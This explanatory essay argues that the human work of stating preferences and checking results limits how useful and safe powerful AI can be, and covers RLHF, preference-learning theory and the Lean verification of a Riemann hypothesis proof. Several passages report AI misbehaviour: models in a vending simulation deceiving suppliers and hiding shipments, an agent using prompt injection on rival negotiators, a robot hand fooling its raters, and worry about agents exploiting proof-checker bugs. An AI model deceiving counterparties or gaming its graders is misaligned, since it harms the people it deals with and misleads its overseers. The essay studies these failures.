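# How human preference elicitation and verification limit the usefulness and safety of powerful AI systems

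## What it means to elicit and verify human preferences

Preference elicitation is getting people to reveal what they want in a form that can train or instruct an AI system. Verification is checking whether a given piece of the system's work or behaviour is what people wanted. Both are long-standing concerns of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One argument holds that the amount of preference information and checking people can supply limits how useful powerful AI can be and how safely people can use it, however capable it becomes.

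### An agent that renegotiates contracts

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to renegotiate its contracts with suppliers. Companies already do this. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that about a fifth of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring enough buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than the better terms were worth, so Walmart used a chatbot. By July 2026, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were running AI negotiators at scale, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) notes that the terms are binding.

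The company needs people at two points. Before the agent starts, someone has to say what a good result is. That presumably includes lower prices, but they also have to decide how much slower delivery may get in exchange and which suppliers the company must keep. After the agent finishes, someone has to check whether the new contracts are good by reading them and perhaps waiting a few months to see whether the goods arrive.

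Sharma (2026), in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, gives the hypothetical example of a procurement agent that renegotiates at scale for small gains, does it perfectly, and ruins a supplier the company depends on. Sharma calls this "hyper-competence applied to a flawed metric". A simulation has produced milder failures of the same kind. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three leading models, each given $500 and the goal of making as much money as it could. All three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a matter of written policy.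 These results, from six solo runs per model and four competitive games, don't establish how often agents would do this in real procurement. They do show how much a bare goal leaves out, since the bank balance is the same whether a discount came from honest bargaining or a false price history.

It is also not obvious what a given company would want the agent to avoid. PYMNTS describes a research competition with over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one high-performing agent used prompt injection (text that another AI system mistakes for an instruction) to trick its opponents into revealing their private positions. Some companies would welcome this behavior in a purchasing agent, while others would stop using the agent because of it.

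Companies already differ on the second point, checking. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, found that a human expert approves the final agreement at Maersk, while Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for some frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval, within limits fixed in advance. People at Walmart still had to set those limits and decide which goods to leave to the software.

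### Telling elicitation from verification

Elicitation means finding out what people want, and verification means checking what the agent did. Suppose an agent wins a 4% price cut from a packaging supplier in return for giving up the penalty for late delivery. Elicitation here means learning from the purchasing manager whether the company would accept that trade. Verification means checking whether the signed contract contains that trade and no further concession in an annex. Either can fail while the other succeeds. A manager may check every clause against instructions that left out what the company cared about most, or may give perfect instructions and then miss a concession in the annex.

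Some preferences are easy to state but hard to verify. "No outsider should be able to read our customer database" is a complete instruction for most purposes, but checking that a program satisfies it means ruling out every input an attacker might try. A program with one security flaw looks much like a program with none. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people missed security vulnerabilities that AI coding assistants had introduced.

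Some preferences are hard to describe but easy to apply. Few people could write down what makes them like a photograph, and many dull pictures would fit a description they wrote, yet anyone can look at two photographs and say which they prefer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) bases a research programme on cases like this. It observes that users often understand their own objectives only implicitly, and it assumes that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. Supplier contracts are hard both to specify and to judge, because a company's priorities are partly unspoken and the documents are long.

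A single judgment can both verify work and elicit a preference. A person who picks the better of two photographs evaluates both and also reveals a preference that a system can learn from. Much of modern training uses judgments in both ways, so three more terms help to keep the roles distinct.

The overseer is the person, with or without tools, who decides whether the AI's behaviour is acceptable. In the contract example, this might be the head of purchasing, using software that flags unusual clauses. The grader assigns the score in training, and can be a person, another AI, or a unit test (a small program that checks another program). A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. If developers train the contract agent on total savings, the savings are the proxy and the program that adds them up is the grader.

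Human grading is still a proxy for what people want. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, and because people could not tell the difference, they rewarded it for appearing to grasp the object.

### How human judgement gets into a model

The large language models behind current agents begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue any text, but it has no particular tendency to help anyone, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that it will tend to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased speech. Developers then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are instructions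 paired with good responses, until it answers questions instead of continuing them.

Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: training a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Casper and colleagues set it out in three steps. The first collects feedback. The model produces an example x, often a pair of responses to the same request, and a person H returns a judgement y, usually a choice between the two:

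y = f(H, x, ε)

Here ε is random noise, included because the same person may judge the same pair differently at different times. The notation also requires the person's desires to fit some consistent scoring rule, which Casper and colleagues assume for simplicity and do not defend as realistic.

The second step trains a reward model, a separate network that gives any output a number r. Developers adjust it until its numbers predict the choices people made. In the most common version, the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

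1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of two points means about 88%. Nobody ever states these scores. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the procedure infers a hidden reward function from preferences that are noisy and may differ from one person to the next.

In the third step, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher on the reward model. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to the version it started from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that on instruction-following tasks, people preferred InstructGPT, an early family of models trained this way, to much larger models that had only been pretrained and given a prompt.

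The most recent stage removes the learned judge. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task and a program scores the outcome. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the examples of a mathematical answer that matches and software tests that pass. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a product of this method, and says the method's advantage is that it removes a component that models could game. This kind of gaming is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to achieve. However, the program records only whether the attempt succeeded or failed at the end, not where the mistake occurred.

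"Verifiable" means something narrower in that phrase than "verification" does elsewhere. A test suite can establish that code passes the tests, but this shows that the code is what people wanted only if somebody wrote the right tests.

Human judgement therefore enters at some stages directly and at others only through what people did earlier.

| Stage | Human judgement it uses |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | People choose and filter the text; nobody scores the outputs |
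| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | People write or select the model responses |
| Collecting comparisons | People choose between outputs |
| Training the reward model | No new judgement; the network fits the earlier choices |
| Reinforcement learning on the reward model | No new scoring by people; developers set penalties and inspect results |
| Verifiable rewards | People choose tasks and decide what counts as a pass; a program scores |

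*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, shows how far direct elicitation can shrink. Its RLHF stage used no new human labels. It took prompts from an existing dataset and scores from an existing open reward model, so the human preferences came second-hand. People still had to recognize that training on the unfiltered prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding, and to decide when an answer was long enough to penalize in the final run.

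The leading companies still pay people for new judgements. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one 2026 model, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also trains the model towards values stated in a written constitution, which elicits preferences by direct statement instead of by comparison. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers of production systems keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models.

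### The argument in five premises

The claim that people's judgement limits powerful AI can be set out as follows.

1. Safe use of a capable AI system needs a signal that matches what people want. Games come with a score. Running a business does not, and Leike and colleagues observe that for such tasks the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. An agent that pursues some other signal will pursue it more effectively as it improves.

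2. That signal rests in the end on human statements and human checks. A reward model imitates choices that people made. A test suite records what some programmer thought the code should do. The contract agent's savings target came from a manager.

3. Human statements and checks are costly and fallible, and they do not grow with the AI's output. Casper and colleagues regard the trade-off between the cost and the quality of feedback as inherent, and they list lapses of attention, missing information and plain difficulty among the sources of error. If the agent drafts ten times as many contracts next year, the purchasing department does not thereby acquire ten times as many readers.

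4. Machines cannot fully supply these statements and checks. An AI system can compare outputs in a person's place, and Leike and colleagues proposed that trained agents should help users evaluate the next agents. The premise is that a human remainder persists, because somebody has to establish that the AI judge tracks what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard worry, that AI feedback may carry over the biases of the model doing the judging.

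5. Copying a trained model does not remove the need. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a developer might hope to pay for human judgement once and spread the cost over every copy. The premise is that new tasks, new users and changed circumstances keep calling for more. A model that has learned what one company wants from its suppliers has not learned what the next company wants.

How well people can say what they want and check what they get limits how useful and safe powerful AI can be, even as the systems become more capable.

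The argument needs its last two premises. Without them, someone could accept that human judgement is necessary and scarce but still reject the conclusion, arguing that machines can do the judging or that people can judge once and have the result copied. The word "fully" also matters. If sound AI screening leaves the purchasing department only one contract in a hundred to read, the fourth premise is still true, but the limit is a hundred times higher. The argument implies that a limit exists but doesn't establish its size.

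### A limit on usefulness and a limit on safety

The conclusion can be read as a claim about usefulness. If a company requires a buyer to read every contract, it can sign only as many as its buyers can read, however many the agent drafts. It may also never assign the agent some of the work, because nobody can describe a good result precisely enough. The company forgoes the value of the unsigned contracts and unassigned work, but it may be perfectly safe.

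In the other reading, which is about safety, the company signs the contracts unread, so nothing limits the agent's output. Volume rises and the reported savings look excellent, but the share of the agent's work that anyone knows to be acceptable falls. The company gets whatever the agent's training and instructions led it to pursue, which may be what the company wanted or something closer to the vending-machine results.

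A company can make an AI system more useful by dropping the approval step, but this adds risk. Walmart limits both the risk and the loss of usefulness by choosing low-margin goods for its unsupervised deals, since mistakes on those goods cost the least.

Testing the two readings also requires different evidence. If the amount of work that people have good reason to value kept growing quickly while the hours they spend on instructions and checks stayed flat, that would count against a tight limit on usefulness. It would not settle the safety question, because rare but serious failures could be accumulating in the work nobody checked. Evidence against the safety reading would have to show that systems behave acceptably on work that no person checks, and someone would have to verify that evidence too.

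## How much people must say before a system knows what they want

The second premise of the argument is that the signal guiding an AI system ultimately depends on human statements and checks. This dependence would hardly limit the system if a few sentences were enough to tell it what people want. A purchasing manager could spend an afternoon describing what the company wants from its suppliers and leave the rest to an agent. But if the agent needed the manager to decide every contract clause, it would save the manager very little work. How much people must say depends on how much each answer conveys and how much the system already knew.

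### What one comparison conveys

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Only the gap between the scores r(A) and r(B) matters, so adding ten points to every output's score changes no prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

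Developers fit a reward model by penalizing the network for each human choice. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that choice. Suppose it scores A half a point above B, which implies a 62% chance that a person picks A. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.47 and training widens the gap a little. If the person picks B, the penalty is 0.97 and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. Developers train a reward model because, after enough choices, it can also score outputs that nobody has compared.

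Information theory puts a ceiling on what each choice can teach. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand, so a choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit. A judge who is right with probability p conveys at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. For a judge who is right 80% of the time, this comes to 1 − 0.26 − 0.46, or about 0.28 bits. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that developers need 10,000 bits to pin down what people want. They then need at least 10,000 / 0.278, or about 36,000 comparisons.

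| How often the judge is right | Most bits per comparison | Fewest comparisons for 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 344,000 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 84,000 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 36,000 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19,000 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 14,000 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 10,000 |

These are minimums, because they assume both answers to every question are equally likely until the judge responds. If the reward model already gives A a 95% chance of being preferred, even a perfect judge's answer conveys only 0.29 bits on average. They also assume mistakes are random. If a judge always prefers the same kind of confident but wrong answer, further comparisons only train the reward model to prefer it too.

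Each comparison also conveys very little information. Computers store plain text at about eight bits per character, so 10,000 bits is 1,250 characters, or roughly 200 words. A short written brief could in principle convey as much as those 36,000 comparisons, if the writer knows what to include and the system understands it.

### An hour of human judgement

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used a small number of human comparisons to train simulated robots and game-playing agents without letting the agents see the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and picked the better clip. They could also mark the two as equal or as impossible to compare. The researchers trained a reward model on these answers while using it to train the agent. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment with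 real people used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. On seven Atari games, results were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than a comparable method using the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

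The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no existing score, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. Each comparison had four possible answers, so it could convey at most two bits, and all 900 could convey at most 1,800 bits, or 225 characters of text. A joint-by-joint description of a backflip would be much longer, but people did not have to supply one because the simulated physics ruled out most movements and the agent found a workable one by trial and error. But a good supplier contract is harder to recognise than a backflip, which anyone can identify in two seconds.

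The system also needed answers throughout training. In a test with simulated judges, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, and agents playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to very long rallies. They concluded that people need to give on-policy feedback, meaning judgements of what the system in training is currently producing.

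### When judges disagree

Human answers were usually somewhat less useful than perfect ones. Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. On most robotics tasks, human feedback was between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient. On the Atari games, the program often needed 40% fewer labels to do about as well as people. The researchers suspected that the gap came from mistakes, an uneven pace of labelling, and inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run. In fitting their reward model, they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so this implies an accuracy of at most 95%.

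Disagreement between judges is an error when the goal is to win at Pong, but on other questions people want different things. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) asked participants which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a system should accept. The answers had an average entropy of 0.77 bits per question, where zero means everyone agrees and one means an even split. A question with that entropy divides people about 77 to 23, so two people picked at random would disagree about 35% of the time. The researchers chose topics that have no single correct answer, so the figure doesn't measure disagreement in general. Most participants were online recruits without relevant expertise.

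The Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish disagreement caused by error from disagreement caused by real differences in preference. Suppose 80% of labellers always prefer A and 20% always prefer B. The pooled data look the same as the answers of one person who prefers A but chooses B by mistake a fifth of the time, and the reward model scores A about 1.4 points higher in both cases. Collecting more comparisons brings developers closer to what everyone wants if the disagreement comes from error, but if people really differ, it only gives a more precise estimate of how many of them the system will disappoint.

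Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite a proof in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that RLHF on pooled labels is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives options points for how high each voter ranks them. Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, so an output that most labellers slightly prefer can win even if it seriously harms a few. Developers could learn each group's preferences separately, but they would need more labels. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that this trade-off is unavoidable because no RLHF system can at once represent diverse values closely, keep its data and computing needs manageable, and withstand attacks and changed conditions.

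### Why watching people is not enough

Instead of asking questions, an AI system could try to infer what a company wants from the thousands of decisions recorded in its past contracts. Researchers call this approach inverse reinforcement learning. However, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows exactly what that person would do in every situation.

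One model of a person has two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A planner p, which contains all the person's skill, bias and error, turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation. An observer knows π and looks for a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π. But every possible reward function fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

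Suppose a manager has renewed with the same packaging supplier for ten years at a high price. The manager may value reliability and choose well, or may want the lowest price and renew out of habit. It is also mathematically possible that the manager wants nothing and acts this way regardless, wants at each moment to do exactly what they do, or hates all of these actions and reliably picks the worst option available. All of these explanations fit the record perfectly, and no further observation would rule any of them out.

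An agent that guesses wrong about what people want could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the agent does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and found that it doesn't help. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to generate π, so none can be much shorter than π. The three strange explanations consist of π plus a few short operations, so they are close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also produces one that is about as simple,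 in which the manager wants the exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer than the strange ones. A sensible explanation has to include a lot of detail about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on whose idea of rationality it follows. These ideas differ between cultures and individuals, and even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

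"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that an observer cannot work out what people want from their behaviour alone. The observer also needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Asking people questions does not avoid this, because answering is also behaviour. For example, the Bradley-Terry model, which turns people's choices into scores, assumes that people tend to pick what they like better. A developer who assumed the reverse could flip the sign of every score and fit the same answers equally well.

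That assumption takes one sentence to state, and few people would dispute it. So the theorem shows that some information has to come from outside the data, but not that it has to be long. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions about the planner and the reward function would be enough for an observer to infer the rest from plenty of data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one such assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. It would explain many biases without the need to list them one by one, and it might exclude the perverse explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out in practice.

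### How the cost grows with more goals and more people

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree about many objectives at once. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is real, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

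The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and don't try to deceive each other. Nayebi treats this as a best case, so that anything hard here should be at least as hard in practice. Even so, some sets of objectives and starting beliefs require at least

Ω(M N² log(1/ε))

bits, whatever procedure the agents use. The Ω means "at least some constant multiple of". Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Precision is cheaper, since tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the logarithm. If the unknown constant were one and ε were 0.01, ten objectives and three agents would need about 600 bits, while a thousand objectives and a hundred agents would need about 66 million.

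This bound is for worst cases that Nayebi constructed for the proof, and real preferences may have much more structure. The N² also counts every pair of agents, including pairs of AI systems. In *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, an informal summary of the work, Nayebi observes that people often don't care whether AI systems agree with each other, so the communication needed in practice may grow only in proportion to N. Nayebi therefore considers the number of objectives the more serious bottleneck.

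Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible, within a number of messages on the order of

M N² D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

The first term covers the messages the agents need to reach a common prior, a shared set of starting beliefs. Once they have one, the number of further messages no longer depends on D. This matters because D, the number of situations an objective might depend on, can be extremely large in a complex environment.

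Agents with limited computing power do worse. Nayebi constructs a case with one rare state where agents that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling must do an amount of work that grows exponentially with D. Nayebi also calculates that two limited agents with a single objective might need more steps than the universe has atoms, but this calculation uses an upper bound for one procedure, and a better procedure might need far fewer. The result about rare states is more worrying for an overseer, because a mistake may do the most damage in a rare state. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a short list of objectives and concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

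### What a pretrained model already knows

A model that has read a large share of what people have written may start out with beliefs quite close to theirs. A commenter on Nayebi's summary suggested that human values might be complex but almost entirely deducible from pretraining data, so that after pretraining people would only have to point the model to what it had already learned. Someone replied that the bound still applies, because the model has to resolve the same ambiguity during pretraining. The commenter accepted that, but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

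The reply is right that the bound counts all the information that has to pass between the parties. But the limit on usefulness depends on how much people still have to say, and the commenter is right that text they have already written for other reasons requires no further effort from them. If pretraining supplies most of the 10,000 bits in the earlier illustration, the required number of comparisons falls in proportion.

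*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports early evidence for this in a much simpler setting. Agents trained around simulated people picked up information about those people's preferences without being told to, and extracting that information reduced the data needed to predict preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of current methods, think that language models may learn roughly what words like "helpful" and "honest" mean by imitating how people use them. A purchasing manager doesn't have to explain to such a model what a late delivery is or why it is bad.

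The model still needs to find out what is particular to this manager, and it can ask. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this approach in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025), the published version of the 2023 study. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model interviews the user. They divided 388 participants among several ways of stating preferences, each with a limit of five minutes. In the GATE groups, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for the participant to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. For the article recommendations, two more groups labelled existing examples, which the researchers chose at random for one group and for variety for the other.

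Every participant then answered a set of test questions, and the researchers had GPT-4 predict the answers from what that participant had said. The questions covered 16 articles, 28 scenarios about stealing bread, and 54 email addresses. The researchers measured the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer, and gave more credit to methods that improved the predictions early in the five minutes.

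In the article and email address tasks, GPT-4 predicted people's answers better after interviewing them with open-ended questions than after reading the paragraphs they wrote. In the task about stealing bread, the two methods did about equally well. Open-ended interviews also led to better predictions than both kinds of labelling in the article task. All three styles of interview improved on the guesses GPT-4 made with no information about the participant, but in the email task the improvement was statistically significant only for interviews that asked about borderline cases. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

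In the email task, GPT-4 predicted slightly less well after reading a participant's description of their own views than it had without one. Chance may explain this, but Li and colleagues also found that some people had misdescribed their views. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in .edu. The researchers also tried replacing participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters. This imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral questions, so they still needed to ask real people about those.

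The study is small, its participants were English speakers from the United States, and stealing bread is a simple moral problem. It also used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Current models are far stronger and would probably ask better questions and learn more from the answers. Even so, a few minutes of conversation measurably improved the predictions, which suggests that people don't always have to supply tens of thousands of judgements.

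### Whether preferences are the right thing to ask about

All of this assumes that people have preferences for a system to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that often they don't. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a materially secure country with no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, yet not consider them equal. If the options were exactly equal, adding a small payment to one would decide the choice, but here it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people do have such gaps in their preferences. A Bradley-Terry model can't represent these gaps because it gives every output a score, so any two outputs are either ranked or tied. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as incomparable, then left those answers out of the data.

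Preferences also change as people learn new facts, get used to what is available to them, or set out to acquire a taste. A system that learned a person's wishes last year may therefore be acting on wishes the person no longer has. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with an AI system, so a system could get high approval by shaping what people want. An interview like GATE's might shape preferences by accident. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the test answers of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no difference. However, they compared the share of each group that said yes, so they would have missed changes that cancelled out.

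Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They would align each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and they think RLHF already does something close to this. Labellers usually say which response is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which they would want for themselves, and their choices are evidence about what those standards require.

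A standard for good assistants would save some elicitation work because it applies to every user, so developers could largely work it out once, whereas they have to learn individual tastes from each person. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the assistant would still have to learn what each user wants. They also think that everyone with a stake in a standard should help negotiate it, which again requires the work of getting many parties to agree.

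They don't object to learning preferences for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Grocery shopping is one of their examples, and many supplier contracts are similar. A company can say how many days of delay it would accept for a 4% discount. But it may not have decided whether to drive a small supplier out of business for the same 4%, and an interview can't elicit that preference until someone at the company has formed it.

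### How much the second premise limits

The second premise still holds, since even a well-read model learned from human statements, and somebody still has to supply the assumptions that connect what people do with what they want. But the amount people must add can be small. Suppose the contract agent has 200 open questions about what its company wants, each as uncertain as the average question in Li and colleagues' study. Answering them all would take at most 154 bits of information, which a judge who is right 80% of the time could supply in about 550 well-chosen comparisons, and perhaps much faster by talking.

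People must say more when many of them with different wishes share a system, when the system has many separate goals, or when their wishes keep changing. Choosing which 200 questions to ask is also hard. The participant with the rule about email addresses did not think of .edu until a .edu address appeared on the screen. Likewise, a purchasing manager may never mention protecting a supplier that the company depends on, and may realise this matters only when reading a contract that would ruin the supplier.

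## When people can tell whether an AI's work is good

People can often recognise good or bad work that they could not have produced or described in advance, as the purchasing manager does when reading a contract that would ruin a supplier. They can do this much more often for some kinds of work than for others, even when they have only one item to judge and aren't tired.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

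A person can factor 8,051 by hand by trying one prime after another until 83, the twenty-third, divides it evenly and gives 97. Checking someone else's answer takes one multiplication. The gap widens as numbers grow, because doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work of long multiplication but squares the number of divisors a person may have to try.

A mathematical proof may take a century to find, but once it is complete, a reader who knows the rules can check it step by step. Similarly, someone who can't write a program that sorts a list can still run one and see whether the list comes out in order. In both cases, the answer contains everything a person needs to check it.

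It is harder to show that something is absent, such as a security flaw, because a tester can't try every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Testers therefore try the inputs they think of, and they miss any flaw that appears only on other inputs.

Long-term advice is hard to check because it concerns events that haven't happened yet. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, has described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can build the machine and see what happens, or refuse and give up every design they don't understand.

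### Three questions about a task

How well people can judge an AI's work depends in large part on whether an automatic check exists, how long the results take to show, and whether they can see what the system saw.

| Task | Automatic check | When results show | Does the judge see what the system saw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number | Yes | At once | Yes |
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | Yes, once people agree on the statement | Within hours or days | Yes |
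| Writing code to pass given tests | Yes, for the tested inputs | Within minutes | Yes |
| Writing code with no security flaws | Partial | When an attacker finds a flaw, if ever | Yes, but may not recognise a flaw |
| Answering a question about a long document | Rarely | Once someone reads the document | Only if the judge reads it too |
| Negotiating a supplier contract | Partial, such as for prices and dates | After months | Usually only the contract |
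| Advising on a company's strategy | No | After years | Rarely |

When work can't be checked automatically, people can still judge it if the results come quickly. Anyone can compare a forecast for tomorrow with tomorrow's weather, and after a few hundred forecasts it is clear how far to trust the forecaster. A company that follows a strategy for ten years gets only one result and never finds out how the alternatives would have gone, so it can't easily separate good advice from luck. Waiting for results also doesn't help if the mistake is irreversible. A company might learn that its contract was too harsh on a supplier only when deliveries stop, and by then the supplier may have closed.

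### A proof of 17 million lines

The strongest example of AI work that is easy to check is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the line where the real part is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading the code at one line per second without sleeping would take 197 days.

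A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. They applied four tests from a blog post published the week before, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
2. The code has to compile.
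3. The code has to prove that statement and not a different one.
4. The proof has to be valid.

Computers did most of the work on the last three, but the first needs people. Xena illustrates this with a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. Nobody could prove this statement, but it would be worse to accidentally include a condition that no numbers satisfy. The statement would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a worthless proof of it.

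Before Alpöge published the proof, people had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. After the proof was published, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

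The checking program could also have been wrong. Lean uses a small trusted program, the kernel, to accept or reject proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, to deal with the risk. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. It accepted the Riemann proof, as did Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

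*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checker found no errors in almost 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results.

Other theorems are harder to state. Xena notes that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines of definitions that were not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of that theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and describes the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable evidence,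 since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and therefore unprovable, but it is weaker than having an expert read the definitions.

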